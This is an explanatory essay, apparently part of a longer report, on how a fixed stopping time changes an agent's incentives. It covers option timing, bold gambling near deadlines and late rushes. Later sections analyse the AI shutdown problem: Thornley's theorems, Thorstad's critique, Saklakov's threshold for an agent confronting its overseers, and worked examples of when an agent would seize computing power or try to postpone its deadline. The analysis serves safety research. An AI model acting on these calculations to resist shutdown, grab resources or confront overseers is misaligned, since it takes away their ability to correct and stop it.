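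If the agent loses nothing by waiting (δ = 0), it should never act early. Pindyck makes this point about an option on a stock that pays no dividend, which the holder should keep until it expires. An agent with many such options and a known stop should delay all its irreversible acts until the last step, then carry out every one whose benefits appear to exceed what it gives up. A monitor that had seen no irreversible acts before the last step would have little reason to expect none on that step.

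Risk aversion can make the agent act sooner. Grasselli assumes that an investor who acts receives the project's current market value, while one who waits is exposed to further changes in it. The more the investor dislikes risk, the lower the threshold for acting, and for extreme risk aversion it falls to the cost of investing. The result would not apply to an agent whose risks begin only after it acts, such as one that signs an untested contract.

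### How fast the option loses value

The option's value falls more slowly than the time left. In the models of Pindyck and of McDonald and Siegel, the variance of the project's future value grows in proportion to time, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of time.

Suppose the project is worth exactly its cost today, so that acting now would earn nothing. Options traders call such an option *at the money*. If the agent waits for a time T, the project's value will have moved up or down by a typical amount of σV√T. The agent acts only if it has moved up. For a normal distribution, the average of these gains, counting losses as zero, is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so

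option value ≈ 0.4 · σ · V · √T

With σ at 20% and a cost of 1, the option is worth about 0.08 with a year left and 0.04 with three months left, so it loses only half its value in the first three quarters of the time. Similarly, an agent that starts with 100 steps still has half the option's original value when 25 remain, and it loses a tenth of the original value on the last step.

The square-root approximation ignores discounting and the chance to act early, so it works only for short periods. McDonald and Siegel calculate that an at-the-money option that never expires is worth 0.25 of the cost when r and σ² are equal and the project's value has no expected growth. The approximation would reach that value after about ten years and then keep rising without limit.

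The formula also holds only if information arrives steadily. If everything the agent could learn will come in a single announcement before the stop, the option keeps its value until that announcement.

### When the benefits end at the stop too

The threshold table assumes that the project keeps its full value however late the agent starts it. This assumption fits an agent that is scored on a final valuation or cares about what happens after it stops. If the benefits end when the agent stops, each step of waiting also reduces the project's value.

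In the contract example, the benefits end at the stop but signing is free, so the agent always has a reason to sign. Now suppose signing costs 1. With h days left, signing at once is worth 0.6h − 1, and waiting a day is worth 0.8(h − 2) if at least two days remain. The agent should wait with four or more days left. With three days left, the two choices are equally good. With two days left, it should sign at once, and on the last day it should not sign, because signing would lose 0.4 on average.

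A higher cost removes the period in which the agent should act without waiting for news. At a cost of 2, it should wait for the news with four or more days left and do nothing with three or fewer. The deadline therefore makes an agent more willing to take an irreversible step only if the step's benefits in the time left would exceed its cost. Deleting a file or sending a message may take almost no resources, while a large building project takes a lot at the start. Near the deadline, we should expect the agent to take more irreversible steps of the first kind and fewer of the second.

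Balter, Huisman and Kort (2021), in *Effects of Creative Destruction on the Size and Timing of an Investment*, study a similar problem for a firm whose product may become obsolete. Obsolescence comes at random, with the same probability each year, so their model describes an average lifetime rather than a known deadline. They compare a firm that can lose only the project, after it has invested, with a firm that can also lose the option to invest.

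Suppose the discount rate is 4%, σ is 20%, the market has no trend and the size of the project is fixed. If the project never ends, the formula implies that the firm should invest when yearly revenue reaches 8% of the cost. If the project has a 10% chance of ending each year but the option to invest lasts forever, the firm should wait until revenue reaches 28% of the cost. If the event that ends the project can also destroy the option, the firm should invest at about 20%.

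A firm that can lose its option invests earlier than one that can't, because it could miss its chance. But it demands more revenue than a firm whose project never ends, because its project has less time to pay back its cost. A project with a 10% yearly chance of ending needs yearly revenue of 14% of its cost to break even on average. The firm whose option lasts forever demands twice that break-even revenue, and the firm that can lose its option demands 1.46 times it. The shorter horizon therefore lowers the premium for waiting but raises the revenue needed to break even.

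The size of the investment can also change. When the firm chooses its own capacity and the price falls linearly as capacity grows, the firm that can lose its option builds about 28% less than the other firm in this example. Balter and colleagues explain that it invests earlier, when the price is lower, and so spends less. An agent with an uncertain end might likewise take a smaller irreversible step sooner instead of a larger one later.

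Gryglewicz et al. (2008) find that more uncertainty can speed up investment, particularly when the project's life is short and uncertainty is low. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda study a firm that doesn't know when its market will start to decline. They find that if the date becomes more uncertain, the firm may invest sooner and its option may lose value. The usual claim that uncertainty makes agents wait is therefore less reliable when the end date is uncertain.

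In all these cases, the agent only has to start the project before its option expires. If the agent has to finish by the deadline, it may become more willing to invest as time runs out. *Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) discusses this and other end-game effects in research projects. If the agent can postpone the stop, it gains another option, which it would also have to price.

### Do people value waiting correctly?

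People often don't act as the theory implies they should. *To Wait or Not to Wait?* (2020) tested the theory on 185 students at the University of Trento. Each student earned 100 units of experimental money by adjusting sliders on a screen. They could then invest it in a risky project at once, for an average gain of 3 units, or try to buy the right to wait and invest only if the project turned out well.

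In one version, the right to wait was worth 28 units, calculated as if the project's outcome would be known in one year. In the other, the period was two years and the right was worth 40. The ratio of these values is close to √2, as the square-root rule predicts. Students bid between 0 and 30 units without knowing that the price was 20. Anyone who bid at least 20 paid 20, so students gained nothing by bidding less than the right was worth.

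A risk-neutral student should have bought the right in both versions, for an average net gain of 8 or 20 units. Only 39.5% did. Another 39.5% tried to buy it but bid too little, and 21.1% chose to invest at once. The three groups did not differ significantly on a test of attitudes to risk.

Students responded to the value of waiting. When the right was worth 28, 26 out of 89 obtained it, compared with 47 out of 96 when it was worth 40. But average bids across the four groups ranged only from 17.5 to 21.2, below the 25 or so that a student should have been willing to pay even for the less valuable right.

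The researchers also varied how long the students had to sit in the laboratory before learning the outcome. The length of the wait did not affect the payoffs. Of the 92 students who faced a 20-minute wait, 43 obtained the right, compared with 30 of the 93 who faced an hour. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and it came mostly from students offered the less valuable right.

Other experiments also suggest that people understand the value of waiting but tend to underestimate it. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, people who expected more information chose more flexible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. *To Wait or Not to Wait?* describes an earlier experiment in which 114 students invested sooner than they should have, and another in which people learned over many rounds to wait until close to the best time. None of these experiments followed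 the same person as a deadline approached, so they are only indirect evidence of how quickly people lower their thresholds.

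## Checking whether the deadline rewards risky or hurried action

So far the agent has only had to start its project before the deadline. If it also has to finish in time, the deadline can reward haste or risk.

### A research project with a closing date

Rötzer models a firm that has 20 units of time to complete a research project. It receives 3,000 if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't. Its estimate of the remaining cost, K, drifts up and down at random. At every moment, the firm can abandon the project for good, which costs nothing. It can also keep the project alive for 5 per unit of time, making no progress but watching how K changes. Or it can invest fully at 505 per unit of time, of which 5 keeps the project alive and 500 reduces K.

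The random changes are large. In Rötzer's example, a remaining cost K of 2,000 typically moves by about 246 in one unit of time, half as much as full investment would reduce it. A firm that pays 5 to wait might see its remaining cost fall by hundreds, and it can abandon the project if the cost rises too far.

Rötzer works backwards from the deadline and finds that a firm with 20 units of time left should invest fully if K is at most 1,934, keep the project alive if K is between 1,934 and 4,481, and abandon it if K is higher. As time passes, the highest K at which the firm should invest fully rises, peaks at 2,361 with about 5 units left, and then collapses. Rötzer calls this the "now or never" effect.

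It occurs because waiting loses value faster than the project does as the deadline approaches. Suppose K is 2,100. At full speed the work takes a little over four units of time, so the project is worth nearly as much with 7 units left as with 20. But a firm with 20 units left has much more time in which K might fall by luck, so it waits. As that chance shrinks, the firm accepts costs that it would earlier have waited to see fall. The peak comes when the firm has just enough time to finish, since a K of 2,361 takes 4.7 units to work off. After that, the firm can no longer expect to finish such an expensive project.

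Up to the peak, the firm becomes less patient but not reckless. If the cost were certain and time unlimited, it would invest at any K up to 2,601, so even when it is most willing to invest, it is more cautious than a firm with no reason to wait. Near the deadline, however, it also gambles on some projects that it can finish only if K happens to fall.

Rötzer's work is a conference paper with one numerical example. He states that the peak always appears if the cost is uncertain and the firm starts with enough time, but he supports this with computation rather than a proof. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a challenge.

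The result also depends on K changing while the firm waits. In the 1993 model by Pindyck that Rötzer adapts, a firm learns about technical difficulties only by working on them, so it gains nothing by waiting, and a deadline can't make it less patient. We should therefore expect the effect in an agent whose task may get easier by itself, for example because a price falls, but not in one that can discover how hard the task is only by trying it.

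### A target just out of reach

In a smaller example that isolates the gamble, an agent has 1 unit of some resource and needs 4 by the time it stops. At each step, it can either gain 1 unit safely or bet any amount it has on a fair coin flip.

With three steps left, the agent gains 1 unit three times and succeeds for certain. With two steps left, the safe method gets it only to 3, so its best plan is to gain 1 unit and then stake both units on the coin, which succeeds half the time. With one step left, it can reach at most 2, so it can't succeed. The table also gives the highest chance of success for other holdings.

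| Units held | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's *slack* is the time it has left minus the time it needs to finish the task safely. An agent with 1 unit needs three steps to finish safely, so its slack is 0 with three steps left, −1 with two and −2 with one. Throughout the table, an agent with zero or positive slack succeeds without taking risks, an agent with a slack of −1 has to take a risk, and an agent with less slack fails whatever it does.

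An agent sometimes does better to gamble before the last step. Suppose it holds 4 units, needs 8 and has three steps left, so its slack is again −1. If it safely gains 2 units over two steps and then stakes 2 on the last, it succeeds half the time. Suppose it stakes 2 immediately instead. If it wins, it has 6 units and enough time to finish safely. If it loses, it has 2 units and can try to double them twice, which works a quarter of the time. Its overall chance rises to 5/8 because gambling early leaves time to recover from a loss.

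### Bold play

Mathematicians have studied such problems as gambling. In the classic version, a gambler with a fortune f between 0 and 1 wants to reach 1 and makes even-money bets, each with a less than one-half chance of winning. Dubins and Savage proved that the gambler should always stake the smaller of f and 1 − f, the most possible without overshooting the goal. They called this strategy *bold play*, as Schweinsberg (2004) recounts in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*.

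Suppose a gambler holds 1 unit, needs 4 and wins each bet with probability 0.45. If it bets everything each time, a strategy called bold play, it needs two wins in a row and succeeds about 20% of the time. If it stakes a tenth of a unit at a time, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time, because it makes many more bets and loses a little on average with each one.

This gambler has no deadline and is bold because the odds are against it. A deadline can make a gambler bold even when the odds are favourable. If the chance of winning each bet is 0.55 and there is no deadline, the gambler should make small bets. With stakes of a tenth of a unit, it reaches 4 about 87% of the time, and play lasts roughly 246 bets on average, including the runs in which it goes broke. If it can make only two bets, it has to stake everything both times to reach 4, and it succeeds 30% of the time.

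Bold play is the best response to a limit on the number of bets only in some games. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2007) proves that it is optimal when the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. Outside those conditions, it isn't guaranteed to be optimal from every starting fortune. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that bold play is also optimal in continuous-time versions of two unfavourable casino games when playing time is limited.

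An agent that can do productive work as well as gamble has an option that Dubins and Savage's gambler lacks. In our first target example, an agent with two steps left that followed bold play would stake 1 unit and then 2, and would succeed a quarter of the time. If it worked first and then gambled, it would succeed half the time.

The size of the gamble can depend strongly on the time left. Yao, in *Explicit Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Limited Playing Time*, lets the gambler choose both its stake and the odds, with every bet losing the same proportion of the stake on average. With n bets left, the best stake is

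(1 − f)^((n−1)/n) − (1 − f)

A gambler halfway to its goal should stake 3.6% of the goal with ten bets left, 7.4% with five, 21% with two and 50% with one. Yet its chance of success hardly changes. If bets lose 10% of the stake on average, that chance is 46.3% with ten bets left and 45% with one. An analyst who looked only at success rates could miss a fourteenfold increase in the gambler's opening stake.

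Browne's *Reaching goals by a deadline* studies an investor who wants to maximise the chance of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date. In the simplest case, the investor can borrow freely at no interest and has one risky asset with volatility σ. With time h remaining, an investor who holds half the goal should put about 0.4/(σ√h) times the goal into that asset. This amount doubles each time the remaining time falls by three quarters, so an investor who is still behind takes larger positions as the date approaches.

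### When urgency favours seizing resources

An agent that is behind schedule may also try to gain resources that would speed up its task. Suppose it can either do 1 unit of work per step or spend three steps trying to seize extra computing power, which would let it do 4 units per step. The attempt has a 30% chance of success, and if it fails, the agent can do no more work.

The deadline's effect on this choice depends on how the agent is rewarded. The table shows the average reward for an agent that earns 1 for each unit of work and for an agent that earns 1 only if it completes 20 units.

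| Steps left | Reward per unit: work | Reward per unit: attempt | Reward on completion: work | Reward on completion: attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 32.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 14.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with a reward per unit should try to seize resources only if it has more than 18 steps left, because it needs time to benefit from the extra speed. The agent with a reward on completion should try only if it has between 8 and 19 steps left. With 20 or more, it can finish safely without the attempt, and with fewer than 8, it couldn't finish in time even with the extra speed. Whether an approaching deadline discourages or encourages seizing resources therefore depends on how the agent is rewarded.

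More generally, suppose a safe method takes m steps and a faster but riskier one takes d steps, including any time spent gaining resources. If only completion earns a reward and delay costs nothing, the agent should take the risk when

d ≤ h < m

An agent will therefore act boldly near the deadline only if its reward depends on reaching a target, it has too little time left for the safe method, and a faster but riskier method can still work in time. If the risky method also reduces the agent's reward, its chance of success must be high enough to justify the loss.

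Without a target, the agent has no such reason to gamble. Suppose we score the agent from the target example on its final holdings instead. If it holds x units with h steps left, it can finish with x + h by working safely. If it uses one step to bet on the fair coin, it finishes with x + h − 1 on average, whatever its stake. So it should never bet, no matter how many steps it has left. A win adds as much to its score as a loss of the same size takes away, whereas an agent just short of a target gains a lot by winning and loses little by falling further behind. If a bet were favourable on average, the agent scored on its holdings might take it with or without a deadline.

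### Switching to the dangerous method

The time a task needs is often uncertain, so the agent has to judge whether it is likely to finish before the deadline. Pardo and colleagues study this in a game called Queue of Cars, where a car earns a reward only if it reaches an exit nine places ahead in time. At each step, the car can stay in the queue, which gives it a 50% chance of moving forward one place, or overtake, which raises that chance to 80% but adds a 10% chance of a collision that ends the game. We assume the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts.

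With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue eventually reaches the exit, so it has no reason to overtake. With a deadline, let A be its chance of success if it moves forward on this step and B its chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of success is 0.5A + 0.5B if it stays in the queue and 0.8A + 0.1B if it overtakes. Staying is therefore better when B is more than three quarters of A, meaning that failing to move forward on this step reduces the car's chance of success by less than a quarter.

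One place from the exit, the car should overtake with one step left and stay in the queue with two or more. Two places away, it should overtake with three steps left but not with four, and three places away, with four but not with five. Reaching the exit from three places away by queueing takes six steps on average, so a car with five steps left is already slightly behind. It can still start with the safer choice of staying in the queue because it can overtake later if it doesn't move up.

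Pardo and colleagues found that an agent trained with access to the remaining time learned to adjust its risks in this way. Agents without that information learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions, and the mixture differed between training runs.

*Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010) analyses the problem of reaching a goal before time runs out. When very little time remains, the best policies are greedy, meaning they favour a short-term gain over any long-term effect. The decision maker in the paper can't read a clock, but it can estimate the remaining time from how many steps it has taken. So hiding the clock from an agent may not stop it from becoming greedy near the end.

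### Working harder near the deadline

A deadline can also make an agent hurry without taking any extra risk. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) models a team whose members don't know how much total effort a project needs. Each member receives a lump sum as soon as the team completes the project, but only if it finishes before the deadline. The cost of effort rises with its square, so working twice as hard costs four times as much per unit of time. Külpmann proves that effort always increases just before the deadline, for a wide range of beliefs about how much work the project needs.

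We can see the reason in the case of a single agent that doesn't discount. Suppose the prize is 1, each unit of effort has the same chance of completing the project, and we choose the units and the cost so that Külpmann's equation becomes

effort = 2/(1 + h)

The agent's effort rises from 0.2 with nine units of time left to 1 with one unit left and 2 at the deadline. With nine units left, it can expect a net reward of 0.9 by carrying on, so finishing immediately would gain it only 0.1. At the deadline, it can expect nothing unless it finishes, so finishing gains it the full prize of 1.

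This result depends on how the cost of effort grows and when the reward arrives. Külpmann points out that a closely related model has no last-minute rush because the cost of effort is linear, and that another has none because the team receives its reward at the deadline even if it finishes earlier. So knowing that an agent has a target and a deadline isn't enough to predict a rush.

In *Collaborative Work Dynamics in Projects with Co-Production*, Rahmani, Roels and Karmarkar study a client and a vendor whose project is worth more the further it gets. They find that both should work hard when the deadline is close and the project has made little progress. In one example with 20 periods, the client can raise the chance of progress from 78% to 82% with extra effort that costs 5.1. In the last period, the extra effort is worthwhile if the project has advanced 12 steps or fewer, but not if it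 has advanced 13 or 14, because each further step adds less value. Earlier, a client with little progress can save the effort and hope to catch up.

The deadline effect disappears if the vendor receives a fixed fee per period and a fixed bonus at the end, and the client can't verify how hard the vendor works. In the last period, the vendor gets the same payment whatever it achieves, so it gains nothing from extra effort. Rahmani and colleagues also mention an earlier model in which a project earns revenue continuously. In that model, effort should fall over time because earlier improvements earn revenue for longer.

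Increasing effort alone isn't evidence of a deadline effect. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, Grossman and Shapiro find that a firm should work harder as its project nears completion, and should prefer a riskier project to a safe one of the same expected difficulty. To detect the effect of a deadline, an analyst should compare agents with the same progress but different amounts of time left.

### Penalties that arrive too late

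A penalty that would come after the stop deters an agent less. If an audit catches violations three steps later, it gives an agent that cares only about reward before the stop no reason to avoid violations in its last three steps. This applies to per-step rewards too. In a game from Pardo and colleagues, the best plan was to jump into a trap on the last step. The agent doesn't need a target or a taste for risk to act this way, because the action doesn't reduce the reward it cares about. A developer could preserve the deterrent by settling the agent's score only after the audit.

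### Evidence from foraging and drilling

Biologists have looked for similar behaviour in animals that need a certain amount of food. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, a small bird, chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a variable number but the same average. The birds preferred the variable feeder when they were short of energy and the constant one when they had plenty. A recent version of the theory predicts indifference to risk when energy is very low or very high, much as the agent with a target has no reason to prefer one action over another when it is certain to fail. However, *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that many other tests of this rule found only weak support.

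Firms with expiring oil and gas leases give clearer evidence of hurried action. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studied natural gas wells in Louisiana, where a firm loses its lease if it doesn't start drilling by a fixed date. It found that firms started an unusually large number of wells in the last months before that date.

An ordinary expiring option could explain much of this, since its holder often does best to act late. But such an option shouldn't make its holder accept an expected loss, and Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that some of the wells had negative expected profits, especially those that firms drilled just before they would have lost a lot of land. These firms accepted a loss to extend their leases, because a single productive well extends the lease for as long as it keeps producing and lets the firm drill more wells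 later.

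## Checking whether the agent can move the deadline

The firms that drilled at a loss to keep their leases could postpone their own deadline, which we have so far assumed the agent can't do. If it can, some of the results for a fixed stop reverse. An agent with one step left and a fixed stop has little use for power. But if it might gain a hundred more steps, it could gain a lot by trying and would risk almost nothing.

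The first thing to check is whether the agent would value extra time. It may not, because the deadline may be part of its goal. An agent that wants to maximise profit up to 31 December gains nothing by running in January. A second agent may value profit whenever it comes but expect its owner to switch it off on 31 December. The two behave identically if the deadline is fixed, but if it can be moved, only the second has a reason to postpone it. From here on, we assume the second kind of agent.

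### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, an agent that would rather keep running tries to prevent the press, and one that would rather stop tries to cause it. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind the act of interfering with the button.

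The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will usually prefer either a shorter run or a longer one. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. This result requires the agent's preferences to be *complete*, meaning that if it doesn't prefer either of two options, it values them exactly equally, and would prefer whichever one was improved.

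The Third Theorem concerns how much reward an agent will give up to influence a later shutdown. It has four conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are complete.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It is indifferent between two runs that give the same reward at every step and have the same shutdown time.

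The theorem applies wherever such an agent is patient. Write (i, j) for a run that earns i at an earlier step and j at a later one, with all other rewards held the same. The agent is patient in this case if, for some positive numbers e, k and m, it prefers

(i − e, j + ke) to (i, j)

(i, j) to (i + e, j − me)

In words, it would give up e now to gain ke later, and it would refuse an extra e now if that cost it me later. Thornley proves that the agent must then prefer at least one of these:

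(i − e, j + ke) to (i, shutdown)

(i, shutdown) to (i + e, j − me)

The proof compares (i, j) with (i, shutdown). If the agent prefers to keep running, then it prefers (i − e, j + ke) to (i, j), and (i, j) to (i, shutdown). By transitivity, it would give up e now to avoid shutdown later. If it prefers shutdown, then by the same reasoning it would give up e now to bring about shutdown. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

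A more patient agent needs less later reward for each unit it gives up now, so k can be smaller. It will therefore accept a larger loss e for the same later gain ke. In Thornley's example, a useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down at once and finding nothing for one step before shutting down, it would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.

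Thornley concludes that developers face a trade-off, since impatient agents would give up less reward to influence their shutdown but would also be less useful. A deadline only limits how much reward an agent has left to give up. It doesn't make the agent discount later rewards. An agent with γ = 0.5 would give up at most 1 unit now for an endless series of later rewards of 1, while an agent that has a deadline but doesn't discount would give up all the reward from its last step to gain two more steps.

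The theorem also doesn't show that influencing shutdown is worth the sacrifice to the agent in any particular case. Thornley says the key question for impatient agents is whether developers can keep the required sacrifice larger than the agent would accept. He doubts that training agents to be averse to interfering would be enough, because nobody could confirm that the aversion was general and strong enough.

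### What the theorems leave unproved

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe depends on it being hard to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, and that the First Theorem doesn't show this. He doesn't challenge the theorem's proof.

Thorstad's main point is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog likes to eat foul things off the pavement, but drops them when told to. A request to shut down could change an AI agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on might have very bad results, so the agent may expect to do better by stopping. Second, if the agent cares about human preferences, it will no longer be indifferent to interfering with the button, because interfering would mean defying the request.

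Thorstad says we could restore the conclusion only by assuming that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley argues that developers will struggle to make agents that always do what we want, but an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want wouldn't necessarily ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad's reply is weaker for a scheduled stop than for an urgent request, because a closing date set months ahead gives the agent little evidence that its work is harmful, and so less reason to change its beliefs. An agent that respects its owner's wishes would still have a reason to comply. We can include that respect in the Third Theorem by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it defies a request. The theorem still holds, but the agent needs a larger gain to justify interfering.

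Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they never met in training. The theorem starts with a reward function that makes shutdown optimal. If γ is high enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown suboptimal. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that shutdown is unlikely by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise from similar cases. A known deadline adds a second problem, because an agent with few steps left may not have time to return to the state even once.

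### A threshold for confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an agent would pay to end the risk of shutdown. His agent earns 1 per step and has a discount factor γ. If it complies, it has a chance p of shutdown after each step. It can instead "confront" its overseers, which costs C and uses up one step, but always succeeds and removes the risk for ever. Complying is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and confronting is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, so the agent should confront if

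C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to remove this seemingly small risk, because confronting raises its effective horizon from about 50 steps to 100. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, the threshold falls to 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk per step, it is negative, so the agent wouldn't confront even with no penalty.

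The first figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The table keeps γ = 0.99 and the 1% risk while changing one assumption at a time. Where confrontation can fail, we assume failure ends the agent's run.

| Assumption | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| Saklakov's model | 48.75 |
| Confrontation succeeds 90% of the time | 38.9 |
| Confrontation succeeds 60% of the time | 9.2 |
| The agent must also stop after 100 steps, whatever it does | 18.9 |
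| The agent must also stop after 20 steps, whatever it does | 0.57 |
| The agent must also stop after 20 steps, unless it confronts | 82.4 |

If confrontation succeeds less than about 51% of the time, the agent should comply even when confronting carries no penalty. If the deadline is fixed and 15 or fewer steps away, the agent should comply even if confronting carries no penalty and is certain to work, because it can't make up for the step it uses. But if confronting would also remove the deadline, a deadline 20 steps away raises the largest penalty at which confronting is worthwhile, instead of lowering it. Whether the agent can move the deadline therefore matters more here than the exact value of γ or p.

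Saklakov also states that almost all reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He cites Turner and colleagues for this, but their theorems don't prove a claim that strong. His own threshold shows that an impatient agent may have no reason to confront anyone.

Saklakov then treats the overseers as players in a game. If the agent would lose nothing by confronting them, and they know it, they should shut it down first, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. If the agent would lose by confronting them, both sides can do best by leaving each other alone. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, which he says may be very hard to verify.

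In this model, the agent should confront either immediately or never, because it faces the same choice at every step. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting raised the chance of success or lowered the cost. If the agent knows when it will be stopped, it has another reason to wait, because it has less to lose from failure with each step.

### An attempt that may end the agent at once

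Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has h steps left. It can try once to postpone its deadline. The attempt adds 100 steps with probability 0.2, and otherwise the agent stops immediately. The attempt takes no time and has no other penalty.

If the agent has to decide now or never, complying is worth h and the attempt is worth 0.2(h + 100). The attempt is better if 0.2h + 20 is more than h, which is true when fewer than 25 steps remain. The agent gains about the same from success whenever it tries, but it has less to lose from failure as the stop approaches. More generally, an attempt that adds N steps with probability q is better than complying when

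h < qN/(1 − q)

If the agent can choose when to make the attempt, it should wait until the last opportunity, which in the table comes with one step left. Each step it waits earns 1 for certain. If it had tried at once, it would have kept that step with probability 0.2, so waiting gains 0.8 per step on average.

| Steps left (h) | Comply | Attempt now | Attempt with one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
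| 100 | 100 | 40 | 119.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 69.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 44.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 21 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

The 25-step threshold then no longer matters. An agent with a thousand steps left would also plan to make the attempt, but would wait until its last opportunity.

The agent may have a reason to hurry if its chance of success falls over time. With 20 steps left, waiting one step is worth 1 + 119(0.2 − d), where d is the fall in the chance of success per step. If d is above about 0.67 percentage points, this is less than the 24 the agent expects from trying now, but waiting until the end can still be better. For example, if the chance falls by 0.7 points per step, waiting one step is worth 23.97, while waiting until one step remains is worth 25.8. The agent should act at once only if the chance falls by more than about 0.79 points per step.

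With more time left, a falling chance of success can remove the incentive to try to move the deadline. An agent with 50 steps left has too much to lose by trying now. If its chance of success falls by 0.4 percentage points per step, it will be only 0.4% when one step remains, which is too low to justify risking even that step. Steadily improving safeguards could therefore deter an agent whose deadline is distant, but they might prompt an agent whose deadline is near to act sooner.

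The reward scheme also affects whether the agent should try to move the deadline. Suppose a failed attempt cancels everything the agent has earned so far. In a run scheduled to last 100 steps, complying earns 100 in total, while an attempt at any point has an expected total of 0.2 × 200 = 40. The agent should never try, and it gains nothing by waiting, because an attempt always puts the whole run's reward at stake. Like a score settled after an audit, this scheme works only if the agent cares about its final total.

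Trying to move the deadline is a gamble, so an agent rewarded only for completing a task should try it only if it would otherwise run out of time. A developer could remove this incentive by granting reasonable requests for more time.

### Training an agent not to care when it stops

The Second and Third Theorems require complete preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete ones. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is an agent's whole run up to shutdown. The agent prefers some runs to others of the same length, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are, so it chooses at random if offered a short run and a long one.

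Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between running for different lengths of time wouldn't decide at random whether to resist shutdown. In his view, a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so its actions change only how likely each length is. If it has no preference between two lengths, it won't give anything up to make one more likely than the other, a property he calls *Neutrality*. He compares the agent to a customer who likes all the flavours at an ice cream shop equally and so wouldn't bribe the owner to rig the wheel that picks one.

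In his example, an agent wants to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown yields one paperclip instead of none in a short run, and three instead of two in a long run, so the neutral agent allows shutdown.

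Neutrality rules out resisting a stop only if resisting lowers the agent's reward. In the example of the movable stop, trying to move the stop doesn't lower the reward, so the agent does equally well either way in a run of any given length, and Neutrality doesn't rule out trying. If trying took away even a small part of one step's reward, a neutral agent would comply. The agent must also think there is some chance, however small, that the run will be extended even if it doesn't try to extend it. If it were certain of its stopping time, complying and trying would lead to runs of different lengths, and it might choose between them at random.

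Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent can still invest for the long term. The agent acts as if it can't affect when it will stop, so our results for a fixed stop could apply even if it can move the stop. However, it ignores how likely it is to stop at each time and uses weights that its developer sets in training. If the developer later announces an earlier deadline, the agent could keep investing for the old one.

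Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. He describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small gridworlds where they could extend their run. The agents achieved nearly the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness, but the usefulness score compares each run only with the best run of the same length. In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect coins for two steps or extend its run to five. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer run offers. Likewise, a neutral vending agent wouldn't spend a minute asking for an extension that its owner would gladly give.

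Neutral agents can also be reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can work honestly for $1 or steal $2, and that will earn another $100 if it survives to the next step. Stealing raises its chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%. Honest work brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing leaves it $1 richer whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that we could at least shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty.

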